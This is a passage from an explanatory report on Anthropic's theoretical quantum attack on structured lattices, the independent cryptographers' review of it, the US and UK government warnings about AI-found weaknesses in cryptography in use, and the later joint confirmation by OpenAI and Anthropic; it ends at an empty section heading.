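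ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding blocks, while the degree n stays fixed at 256. Anthropic's algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, so this way of adding security does not favour the attack. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives the degrees in standardised lattice schemes as 256, 512 or 1,024, all much smaller than the attack would need. He also notes that Anthropic's paper describes the attack as impractical for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Outside reviewers agreed, and Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) put the running time at longer than the life of the galaxy.

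The result still removes an assumption that people had relied on, that structured lattices are as hard to break as unstructured ones of the same size. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks ignore the structure and treat the two as equally hard. Anthropic proved that for large enough degrees, a quantum computer can use the structure to solve the problem far faster. The theorem does not settle whether the structure also helps an attacker at n = 256.

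### The other three papers

The remaining papers received much less coverage, although Anthropic cited them as its reason for being more confident about unstructured lattices. They contain no attacks and consist mostly of proofs that certain lattice problems are at least as hard as others.

The background problem is finding the shortest vector in a lattice. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* describes it as a puzzle about finding the shortest arrow from one grid point, the origin, to another. Like the puzzle of finding the nearest grid point, it is easy to solve on a sheet of paper but impractical in hundreds of dimensions with any known method, even on a quantum computer.

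In lattice-based cryptography, a proof called a reduction can show that any fast way to break an encryption scheme would also give a fast way to find short vectors in a lattice. Anyone who believes short vectors are hard to find then has a reason to trust the scheme.

In the 114-page paper, Anthropic proved a reduction of this kind for learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from equations with small random errors. Anyone who could solve this problem and had a quantum computer could find an arrow close in length to the shortest in any lattice. Anthropic also proved such a reduction for a related problem called short integer solution, and that reduction does not need a quantum computer.

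The guarantee covers every lattice, which addresses the worry that a problem may be hard only in its worst cases. If a reduction starts from arbitrary lattices and random keys are easy to break, then the problem is easy to solve on even the hardest lattices. Miklós Ajtai proved the first result of this kind in 1996, and Anthropic has extended it to more pairs of problems.

The 95-page paper contains a proof that, when the errors are small, learning with errors is equivalent for quantum computers to finding a full set of short vectors that point in independent directions. A fast quantum method for either problem would also give a fast one for the other, so a cryptographer who trusts that one is hard for quantum computers can trust that both are.

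In the 49-page paper, Anthropic constructed a public-key encryption scheme that is secure as long as a certain yes-or-no question about lattices is hard. The question is whether the closest points in an n-dimensional lattice are at most 1 unit apart or more than about n units apart, given that one of these is true. It gets harder as the gap between the two distances narrows, so a scheme that needs only a narrow gap rests on a safer assumption. The security proof uses only ordinary computation, so anyone who could break the scheme on a laptop could also answer the lattice question on one. A proof that needed a quantum computer would not guarantee this.

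Structured schemes also have reductions, but these lead back to problems on structured lattices, where the new quantum algorithm applies, so they now offer less reassurance. The reductions for unstructured lattices lead back to problems on lattices in general, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on those. It also found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes of either kind. CIRG took the failed search and the new theorems together as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

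A failed search is stronger evidence the harder someone looked. The reductions have much the same limitation as the attack, because they describe what happens as lattices grow. A reduction can lose so much efficiency that it guarantees very little about a key of a particular size. Anyone who discounts the attack because it is asymptotic should also discount some of the reassurance from the reductions.

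### How Anthropic read its own results

Anthropic said the results have no practical consequences for the security of today's systems. It still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. It also said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which both schemes depend.

These statements are consistent, though some headlines reported only the last one. Calling the two schemes among the strongest compares them with the older alternatives, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which Shor's algorithm would break on a far smaller quantum computer. Long-term confidence is a judgement about what researchers may find over the decades in which people will rely on these schemes.

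The invented formulas show why a harmless result can still lower that confidence. If somebody cut the new attack's fixed overhead from 2^400 to 2^100, it would take about 2^199 steps at n = 1,000, compared with 2^300 for the old attack. It would still be impossible to run, but the key would have lost a third of its strength, measured in bits. For the real algorithm, researchers would probably also have to reduce the dependence on rank, and nobody has shown that this can be done.

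Anthropic tried to turn the result into an attack on deployed systems and failed. Press accounts made the failure sound more final than it was. Otto reports that the company concluded the method could not become a real-world threat. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes, at second hand, a BBC report that the method could not be extended into one. Neither Otto nor the quoted BBC report mentions a proof that no extension exists. The failure is useful evidence that the method is hard to extend, because the people and the model that found the algorithm were well placed to improve it. But they had been working on it privately, and publication allowed others to try. CIRG expected improvements in the near future.

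On 30 November, Anthropic published the full papers and proofs so that anyone could examine them. It had sent drafts on 16 November to the US government and to outside cryptographers, several of whom belong to CIRG.

### How this compares with Aaronson's claim

The lattice papers confirm Aaronson's ambiguous post of 25 November if by "bombshells" he meant cryptanalysis results in general, but not if he meant ways to break deployed systems. Anthropic had a major result by then, and outsiders had been reading drafts of it for nine days. Aaronson later described Hoskinson as one of many cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, so many people could have told Aaronson about the result.

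Aaronson's more careful statement of 27 November was much more accurate. The breakthrough he predicted came out three days later, was theoretical, and put no system in imminent danger.

Aaronson then slightly overstated the danger, in contrast to the reassurances. On the Monday, before he had seen the paper, he wrote that these structured problems could no longer be assumed to be hard for quantum computers, and that some "post-quantum" schemes were not really post-quantum, though he said the attack was impractical. After Anthropic published, he added an update, which Tsai quotes, saying that the most important new information was the exponential dependence on rank. How much the result matters for encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

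The disagreement with Anthropic is partly about what counts as hard. To a complexity theorist, a problem that can be solved by a quasi-polynomial method at fixed rank is no longer hard in the sense that cryptography requires. An engineer choosing a key for next year cares how much computation the best attack takes at n = 256, and that amount has not changed.

The papers did not settle whether the rumours of breaks that would immediately endanger working systems were true. Aaronson wrote on 30 November that he still could not trace the source of those rumours. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December are unrelated to the papers.

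## What did independent cryptographers conclude about the lattice papers?

Cryptographers outside Anthropic agreed that the new attack does not endanger any key in use, but disagreed about whether NIST had taken an avoidable risk by choosing structured lattices for its standards. CIRG, whose empty web page had caused excitement on the Sunday, gave the most detailed judgement. It published its first statement on 30 November, the same day as the papers.

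### The review group

CIRG has 21 members, most of them academics in the United States and Europe. They advise on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected, and plan for systems that can survive one. They serve in a personal capacity, so the group's conclusions do not commit MIT, Stanford, IBM or any other employer.

Several members are leading experts on structured lattices. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In 2010 he, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev introduced the structured form of learning with errors that both standards descend from. Peikert, now at the University of Michigan, is also a member. Vinod Vaikuntanathan lists an affiliation with Duality Technologies, whose software computes on encrypted data, a technique that usually relies on structured lattices.

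Some members have a stake in the answer, because their best-known work would lose much of its value if structured lattices failed. The group's statement shows little sign of bias, though. The group expects the attack to improve and wants NIST to standardise alternatives, which people who were mainly defending their own designs would not write.

The group seems to have formed because of Anthropic's result. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that researchers in the field learned of the finding after "Lattice Frontier", a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and that many of the attendees appeared on CIRG's website at the end of the month. It is unclear whether Anthropic presented the work at the workshop or who proposed the group. There was still no public evidence of a practical break when Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst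 of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) reported the launch on 29 November.

CIRG's website lists no funders, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone funds it. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had linked to the site early, said the group had no official tie to the company. But CIRG depended on Anthropic for access, because Anthropic decided which cryptographers saw the results before publication. According to CIRG, only "several" of its members received them on 16 November. They had two weeks to study 541 pages, and they called their statement an initial assessment.

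### What CIRG checked and what it took on trust

CIRG members used AI models to help make Anthropic's algorithm more efficient, then estimated how many operations it would need to break the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. The group reported that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few, under assumptions that favour the attacker, which is why it described the scale of the attack as "galactic".

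For comparison, NIST requires ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as the AES cipher with a 128-bit key, and it estimates that finding such a key by trial and error takes about 2^143 operations on an ordinary computer. An attacker using Anthropic's algorithm would need more than 2^857 times as many operations, and each quantum operation takes far more resources than an ordinary one.

Members tried to improve the attack before estimating the computing resources it would need, so their estimate is a stricter test than one based on Anthropic's original algorithm. But the estimate applies only to the best version they could produce in the time they had.

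CIRG did not report checking the proofs, and it referred to the fast algorithm as Anthropic's claim. This matters little, because Anthropic released computer-checked proofs of the main theorems. CIRG also counted Anthropic's failed searches for other attacks in favour of unstructured lattices, but outsiders cannot tell how thorough those searches were, and the effort may have varied widely between schemes. CIRG therefore urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

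The statement covers only the lattice papers, not the separate weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed five days later. Those weaknesses do not affect the NIST post-quantum standards.

### What CIRG advised

CIRG recommended that organisations continue migrating to post-quantum cryptography, because a delay would prolong their reliance on RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. It also advised adopters of the NIST standards to choose the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM, that means four structured blocks instead of two or three, and the computation needed for Anthropic's attack rises steeply with the number of blocks.

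The group also encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes that rely on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. It wanted engineers to build systems that let them replace one scheme quickly without redesigning the rest. In its strongest language, it urged NIST and other standards bodies to prioritize further public-key schemes of diverse design, "even at some cost in efficiency."

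### Individual judgements

Vaikuntanathan told NPR that there was no cause for panic about the encryption that protects systems such as banking, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). He said the attack mattered only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more", a comparison that was repeated more widely than any other.

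Before Anthropic released the papers, three other researchers spoke to NPR on condition of anonymity. One called the result a surprise "as a theoretical matter". However, they considered the attack completely impractical and thought a relatively simple change to lattice schemes could protect against it if it ever became a threat. NPR disclosed in the same story that it receives financial support from Anthropic.

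NPR also reported that the attack would need at least 2^1000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and therefore many more atoms than the observable universe contains. CIRG's figure of the same size counts operations, not qubits, and a computer can reuse the same qubits for many operations. The reviewers may have given NPR a separate estimate, or someone may have confused the two. Either way, the attack is impractical. Even if it needed only a modest number of qubits, a machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would take about 10^283 seconds to perform 2^1000 of them.

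These opinions are not fully independent. Vaikuntanathan belongs to CIRG, as does Yael Tauman Kalai, who had offered similar reassurance before publication. NPR's anonymous reviewers may also be members.

Aaronson wrote his first assessment on the Monday, from the leaked title alone. He said nobody was in immediate danger because the attack needed a quantum computer, its fixed overheads were apparently enormous, and applications did not seem to use these lattice schemes on their own.

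The third reason is weaker than it looks. Browsers usually pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, but anyone with a quantum computer big enough to run Anthropic's algorithm could also run Shor's algorithm and easily break the elliptic-curve exchange. A hybrid helps against this attack only if the scheme paired with ML-KEM resists quantum computers.

Aaronson did not expect the overheads to protect anyone for long, since they "can be and very often are improved". He predicted that the field would have to fall back on unstructured lattices. The title had mentioned lattices "of small rank" but did not indicate how quickly the required computation grows with rank. After the paper came out, he added the correction about the exponential dependence on rank that Tsai quotes.

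The correction weakens his prediction. Researchers often reduce an algorithm's fixed overheads by refining it, but the dependence on rank is part of the algorithm's growth rate, and reducing it might take a further discovery. In the same update, Aaronson recommended Peikert's commentary on X as "very helpful". Peikert's view carries weight because he helped introduce the problem under attack and belongs to the group that published the CIRG statement. Aaronson's wider concern remained. He spoke of "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography", according to Inquisitr.

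Asked whether the result breaks the standards, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits answers "Not yet." He explains that an attack's success depends heavily on the details of a scheme, such as its rank and the size of its random errors, and that nobody can determine these effects from a growth rate. He still thinks that cryptographers should reassess the key strength of the standards and of FN-DSA. FN-DSA is the other lattice-based signature scheme that NIST selected, and it relies on a different problem over the same family of structured lattices.

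He advises people who already use these schemes to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is more likely to expose their data than this attack is. CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level does not conflict with this, because it is meant for people who are still adopting the standards.

### Was the structure a needless risk?

Everyone quoted so far accepts that the standards are sound today. Much of the disagreement is about NIST's 2022 choice of the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Aaronson asked at the time why designers did not accept larger keys or, in his words, "why dance on the ledge?" He saw Anthropic's result as confirming his fears.

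One earlier warning came in 2014, when researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, described Soliloquy, a structured-lattice scheme they had designed and then abandoned after finding a quantum attack that exploited its structure. That attack did not carry over to the problems behind ML-KEM, and designers could reasonably regard it as a flaw in one unusual scheme. Anthropic's algorithm is harder to dismiss because it applies to the problems the standards rely on.

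Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, is not a CIRG member. Years before the lattice papers, he argued that designers should avoid cyclotomic rings, the kind of structure that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. In 2016 he and his colleagues proposed an alternative, NTRU Prime, which keeps keys small by using a different kind of structure. Anthropic's theorem does not cover NTRU Prime. This supports Bernstein's argument only weakly, because a theorem about one family of lattices is no evidence that another family is safe.

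The usual reply to the critics is that structured lattices are more efficient. They became popular because they keep keys compact and calculations fast enough for production networks, according to *Theoretical lattice speedups show why agility matters* (O'Shei, 2026). A public key in ML-KEM-512 takes up 800 bytes, while the smallest in FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured alternative, takes up 9,616 bytes, about twelve times as many. An internet packet usually carries no more than 1,500 bytes, so the first key fits in one packet and the second needs seven.

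Even ML-KEM's moderately sized keys caused connections to some servers to fail when Google's Chrome browser adopted an early version of the scheme in 2024, because the browser's opening message no longer fit in a single packet.

The calculations grow more than the keys do. Two parties using FrodoKEM can send a short seed instead of its large table of random numbers, but each must still generate the table from the seed and calculate with it. The table has 409,600 entries in the smallest version of FrodoKEM, while in ML-KEM-512, 1,024 numbers determine the whole table. A laptop can do either calculation without its owner noticing. The difference matters more to a company that handles billions of connections a day, or to the maker of a smart card with very little memory.

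Aaronson's question is fair for many uses, since an extra nine kilobytes is trivial beside a two-megabyte web page. The best answer is that efficiency also affects security, because people are slow to adopt encryption that is resource-intensive or troublesome. Ryan notes that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage include it in their designs. Until a service adopts quantum-resistant encryption, anyone can record its traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer is able to. The privacy site anoni.net, in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), regards this as the risk ordinary users should watch for. If larger keys had delayed adoption by three years, eavesdroppers could have stored three more years of vulnerable traffic, though nobody knows whether larger keys would have caused a delay or how long it would have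 been.

So far the structure has reduced users' confidence somewhat but has not measurably weakened security at the key sizes they use. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, stating that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standardised scheme built on it. That supports NIST's decision to standardise structured lattices, but it is a poor argument for relying on them alone. NIST had partly accepted this by March 2025, when it selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. However, HQC is a scheme for agreeing on keys, so it cannot replace ML-DSA.

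CIRG's position lies between the two camps. It wants people to keep deploying the structured standards, but it accepts the critics' main point, that unstructured lattices "may offer fewer avenues for attack" and that more variety is worth some loss of speed. Aaronson expected the field to move away from structured lattices, whereas CIRG wants alternatives to be available if that becomes necessary.

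### What would change the assessment

For CIRG, a key question is whether improvements to the attack "will actually reduce the cost of breaking the NIST standards" or other practical schemes of the same kind. In the update that Tsai quotes, Aaronson uses a narrower test, "whether or not the rank dependence can be improved."

By CIRG's test, a very large improvement in an attack could still change nothing for users. Reducing the number of operations needed to attack ML-KEM-512 from more than 2^1000 to 2^300 would impress theorists and probably make headlines, but attackers would still do better with the older methods. Even an attack that needed fewer operations than those methods would remain theoretical until someone had built a large quantum computer and had the resources to run the attack on it.

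O'Shei argues that if AI models keep finding algebraic shortcuts in structured problems, accepting structure in return for performance will become harder to defend. A series of such results could persuade standards bodies to move away from structured lattices before any single result threatened a real key.

That decision would fall largely to NIST, which had made no statement on the lattice papers when Ryan wrote on 1 December. He expected the assessment to take weeks or months.

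## How did Google and other technology companies respond to the US warning of 2 December?

Two days after Anthropic published the lattice papers, US officials announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Google and seven other technology companies responded late that evening, Wednesday 2 December, with a two-sentence statement. The companies supported the government's advice to replace older encryption and did not mention the discoveries.

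### The two government texts

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, published a notice advising the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up migration immediately. These systems include the government's classified and military networks. On the same day, the NSA published a joint statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their systems.

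Officials said in both texts, in nearly the same words, that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries to the government and that the discoveries affected some cryptography "currently in use". They did not name a company, a scheme or a method. This was still much better evidence than the public had over Thanksgiving, when the claim depended on what unnamed people had told Aaronson.

The two texts give quite different impressions of the danger.

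| | NSA notice | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | People responsible for national security systems | Industry and the public |
| Who made the discoveries | "Frontier SI companies" | "American SI companies" |
| Danger | "a significant threat", together with quantum computing | No "immediate and widespread threat" at present |
| Reason to hurry | Adversaries are storing encrypted data to decrypt later | AI is improving quickly |

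Both assessments can be true, because a threat can be "significant" in the harm it could do without being "immediate." For example, if a military plan has to stay secret until 2045 and an adversary who recorded it today will be able to decrypt it in 2035, the plan's owners already have a serious problem, although nobody can read it yet. The NSA was also describing the combined danger from the new discoveries and future quantum computers, while the joint assessment covered only recent advances in AI.

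The joint statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because officials denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. Their wording would still allow for a weakness that someone could exploit at once in a few systems, or one that affected most systems but would take years to exploit. Officials gave no sign that either was the case, but people who shorten the phrase can leave out the reference to how widespread the threat is. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, summarised the officials' view beneath his headline as "no immediate threat".

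*The Register* reported on 3 December that UK cybersecurity officials had confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, and had said that it posed "no immediate threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

US officials reached their joint assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so the companies helped the government judge how dangerous their own discoveries were. This is hard to avoid when only a few people know the details. The NSA employs many cryptographers who could check the companies' claims, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the judgement was the agency's own.

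Journalists noticed the mismatch between the two texts. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) and *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported them side by side. Neither quotes an official explaining how the two assessments fit together. The NSA had signed both texts and was best placed to explain, but its notice does not mention the milder assessment.

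Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. In his more alarming opening sentence, he wrote that the government was warning that AI models were getting closer to cracking the encryption "that underpins all of modern life", which is much stronger than the official wording he later quotes.

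Some of the urgency came from a 1 January deadline that, as Otto notes, the NSA already had for its own list of approved algorithms. A reminder in early December would have been unremarkable, but the disclosure that AI companies had found something was unusual. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told *Newsweek* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and that he was fairly surprised by it, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

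### What "American SI companies" means

SI stands for "Super Intelligence" in the joint statement, but officials were using it where most people would write AI. Geller replaced it with "[AI]" when he quoted the statement, and other reporters simply referred to AI companies. AI researchers usually reserve the word superintelligence for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, so readers could wrongly take the phrase to mean that the government believed such systems already existed and were breaking codes.

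An earlier NSA release refers to the agency's Super Intelligence Security Center and to a NIST centre that also has "Super Intelligence" in its name. The joint statement calls the latest generation of these models "frontier" models, as the industry does. "American SI companies" therefore means US developers of advanced AI, and the plural indicates that at least two of them had disclosed something.

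### Was the warning about the lattice papers?

The government had received drafts of the lattice papers on 16 November, so it was natural to assume that officials were referring to them. ABC News cited the papers as background to the warning. It interviewed Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who used them as his example of how AI might expose weaknesses in future encryption.

On 2 December Matishak and Martin wrote that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's research. Their reasons for doubt were that the NSA had referred to several companies, whereas the lattice papers came from one, and that the agency's guidance had left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The second reason is much stronger, because the NSA was telling people to move quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which would be very strange advice if the warning concerned a weakness in them. The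 British account also suggested that the warning was not about the lattice papers, since by 3 December they had been public for three days and nobody would have called them undisclosed.

Citing press reports, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warnings. The two companies confirmed on 5 December that they had such findings.

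In its guidance, the NSA also told operators of national security systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that are common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency did not describe any of these methods as broken or weakened, and had not approved them for national security systems before. The instruction to remove a method is therefore not evidence that an AI company had found a flaw in it.

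### The statement by eight companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement, which Anthropic published in full as *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The companies wrote that they "strongly support" the government's guidance that organisations should move to the NIST post-quantum standards and accelerate migration "as soon as possible". They added that they are working to help organisations and governments make the change across the internet.

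The companies did not mention AI, the discoveries or the level of danger. They neither confirmed nor denied that any of them had found a weakness, so signing does not show whether a company had findings of its own. They did not explicitly choose between the government's two assessments, but the phrase "guidance issued" in Anthropic's copy links to the joint statement, the calmer of the two texts, so the companies did not endorse the NSA's description of "a significant threat".

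ABC News called the statement rare, and Tsai quotes a *MacRumors* report that called it extraordinary. It was unusual for these companies to speak together because many of them are rivals. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete to sell cloud computing, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete to build the best AI models. The advice was familiar, since NIST had published the finished standards in 2024 and several signatories already used them.

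These companies' support matters mainly because they can carry out much of the migration themselves. They make the most widely used web browsers and phone operating systems and run a large part of the world's cloud computing. When one of them changes a default setting, millions of people start using a new encryption scheme without having to know it exists. But these changes don't help a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment or a bank that wrote its own software in the 1990s.

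The statement adds very little evidence about the discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that had disclosed findings to the government, which consulted those companies when assessing the findings. Both then endorsed the resulting advice. The other six may have known the details or may simply have agreed that migration was a good idea. Only Cloudflare's chief executive made clear that his company had been told something.

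"As soon as possible" is also not a deadline, though the government had set some. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, organisations have until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange and until 2031 to move them to post-quantum signatures, Matishak and Martin report, while federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. The companies neither endorsed those dates nor proposed earlier ones, so nobody can later show that they missed a target.

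### Matthew Prince's remarks

Matthew Prince runs Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. His post on X revealed far more than the statement his company had signed. "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it," he wrote. He said Cloudflare had been briefed "on something", that it was "a big deal", and that the company could not give all the details yet. He said it was urgent to move encrypted systems to post-quantum standards, which he suggested might be better called "post-AI".

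Prince did not say who had briefed the company or how much they had revealed. But a named executive had now acknowledged that his company had received confidential information, and had put his reputation behind the claim that it was important. Prince's "yet" also implied that he expected more details to come out.

His post does not contradict the joint government statement. The problem can be urgent even if nobody can exploit it today, because replacing the encryption in a large organisation often takes years. Engineers first have to find every place where it is used.

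Prince was less clear about which systems were at risk. Tsai quotes a later line from him without its context: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Prince was probably describing what people should replace. Migration is already meant to replace both families, so we can't tell from his answer which schemes the discoveries affected.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, Prince also said there were things worse than cracking RSA-2048. Anyone who had followed the weekend's rumours could take this as a hint that the companies had done one of those things. The remark is also true in general, since a flaw in how software checks signatures, for example, could let an attacker impersonate a trusted company without breaking any key. The single line Mowshowitz quotes is not enough to tell which meaning Prince intended. Mowshowitz put off a full account until the situation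 was clearer and advised readers to take sensible precautions in the meantime.

Cloudflare sells security services and has promoted post-quantum encryption for years, so Prince had a commercial reason to encourage people to upgrade. That is a reason to take his adjectives a little less seriously, but it casts little doubt on the briefing, which the government's own account makes quite plausible.

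### Google's position

The press coverage records no response from Google to Aaronson's claim over the Thanksgiving weekend. On 2 December, Google signed a joint statement with seven other companies. The statement committed Google to the government's advice on migration but left open whether Google had unpublished results of its own. ABC News named Google in its first sentence and quoted Prince, but nobody from Google. Government officials had not identified the companies that came to them. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed findings on 5 December.

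Google's signature was neither an admission nor a denial that the company had broken codes. Oracle and Apple signed the same two sentences, and nobody had suspected them of breaking codes. But Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had publicly shown less than a month earlier that it could find weaknesses in encryption.

One of the two weaknesses that DeepMind's AI agents found in 1,024-bit RSA makes signatures easier to forge, and the other makes keys easier to factor, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. DeepMind said that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report from 6 November.

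A faster attack can still take a great deal of computation. The team that factored a 768-bit RSA number in 2009 estimated that a 1,024-bit one would take about a thousand times as much work. By the standard estimate for the number field sieve, a 2,048-bit number takes roughly a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. A faster attack could therefore bring 1,024-bit keys within reach of a rich attacker and still leave 2,048-bit keys completely out of reach.

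Officials were probably not referring to this discovery on 2 December, even though some old equipment still uses 1,024-bit keys. The discovery had been in the news for almost four weeks, and British officials were describing something that nobody had yet disclosed.

The episode shows that Google was willing to publish results that weaken an encryption scheme, but this was an easy case. NIST had stopped allowing US agencies to sign with 1,024-bit RSA keys more than a decade earlier, and anyone still using them already had good reason to stop. Publishing put few people at new risk and gave the remaining users another reason to upgrade. Whether to publish a finding about 2,048-bit keys would be a much harder decision, and Google's choice in November is a poor guide to what it would do then.

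Google may also have accidentally contributed to the RSA rumour. BigGo Finance reported on 26 November that people had identified the six mathematics papers that Google Research had released the day before as the rumour's likely source. It cited Ledger's Charles Guillemet as saying that the papers dealt with the number field sieve.

Mathematicians had long estimated how the sieve's running time grows, but the estimate relied on unproved assumptions. Guillemet explained that the papers removed the need for those assumptions. The sieve's speed and the recommended RSA key lengths have not changed. Someone who saw only that Google's AI had produced a theorem about factoring could easily have concluded that factoring had become easier.

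The papers cannot have started the rumour, however, because people on X had been speculating since October. At most, the papers gave those people something to cite.

### Bitcoin holders

The warning mattered particularly to cryptocurrency owners, because bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves and no bank can reverse a theft. On 3 December, hours after the US warning, 50 bitcoins were moved out of each of four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. The coins went to newer, more secure types of address. CoinDesk linked the timing to renewed fears that quantum computers would threaten old wallets.

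The change of address type is a sensible precaution. Many of the earliest bitcoin addresses show the owner's public key. Several later types show only a hash of the key, the short fingerprint described earlier, and reveal the key when the owner spends the money. With these types, an attacker who could work out secret keys from public ones would have less time to do it.

Fifty bitcoins was the standard reward for adding a block of transactions to the network in 2009, so the owners had probably left these coins untouched since receiving them nearly 17 years earlier. The coins were moved the day after a government warning, which is unlikely to have been a coincidence. But one person may have controlled all four wallets, and 200 bitcoins is about a thousandth of one per cent of the bitcoins in existence. The transfers may therefore reflect the caution of one or a few early owners rather than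 a wider loss of confidence in the currency.

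## What did OpenAI and Anthropic confirm on 5 December?

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and that the government had been referring to these findings on 2 December. They did not name the affected schemes.

### What the companies said they had found

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet." "Separately" suggests that neither company got its finding from the other, but it leaves open whether they found the same weaknesses.

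The companies credited researchers who were testing models, while most reporters credited the models. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press story, and Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) both open with the models finding the weaknesses. The difference matters a lot for judging what the models can do alone, unless a researcher just typed in a question and the model did the rest, as Kobeissi described for the lattice result. The companies did not describe how researchers and models divided the work.

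The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. In episodes like the faulty Infineon chips of 2017, by contrast, one manufacturer had made a mistake and RSA itself was fine. A mathematical weakness affects everyone who uses the vulnerable form of a scheme, however carefully they programmed it. Fixing the code does not remove it, so users usually have to move to longer keys or another scheme. The companies recommended moving to the NIST post-quantum standards.

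The companies did not discuss whether somebody else had found the weaknesses first, which is possible if the weaknesses have always existed. The day before the statement, Christopher Soghoian, who writes about privacy and national security, asked in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, had already known about them. He wrote that only people with access to classified information could answer.

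The companies said the findings do not affect the NIST post-quantum standards, because these rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. This rules out these particular weaknesses in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it does not guarantee their security in general. Anthropic had said five days earlier that the lattice papers lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and it did not withdraw that assessment in the new statement. The companies did not name any other scheme as unaffected.

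The best outside support for this claim comes from the NSA, which was telling the operators of America's most sensitive networks to adopt the same standards. NIST's support is weaker. Late on 3 December it posted a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but as Soghoian points out, that sentence concerns the research Anthropic had reported, which appears to mean the lattice papers. NIST did not seem to address the private disclosures.

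The companies also wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public." On 2 December, the three US agencies had denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. The companies' denial also covers immediate threats that aren't widespread, but it is limited to threats to the public.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had told journalists on 3 December that there was no immediate threat and that people generally should not worry about the security of their bank accounts (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security." That is less reassuring for an embassy or a weapons manufacturer, whose adversaries are foreign governments, than for a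 bank customer.

The companies did not explain why there is no immediate threat. It may be that nobody can afford to run the attack, in which case people would still be safe if the method leaked. But if the attack is harmless for now only because the people who know about it don't intend to use it, a leak could put people at risk.

In their remaining claims, the companies cleared up what had been unclear on 2 December. They wrote that the government had referred to "these discoveries" in its announcement that day, and they linked to the NSA's notice, the more alarming of the two official texts. They neither repeated nor disputed the notice's phrase "a significant threat". They also wrote that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. Whitehouse had already said that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research and concerned other algorithms that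 are currently in use.

### What they left out

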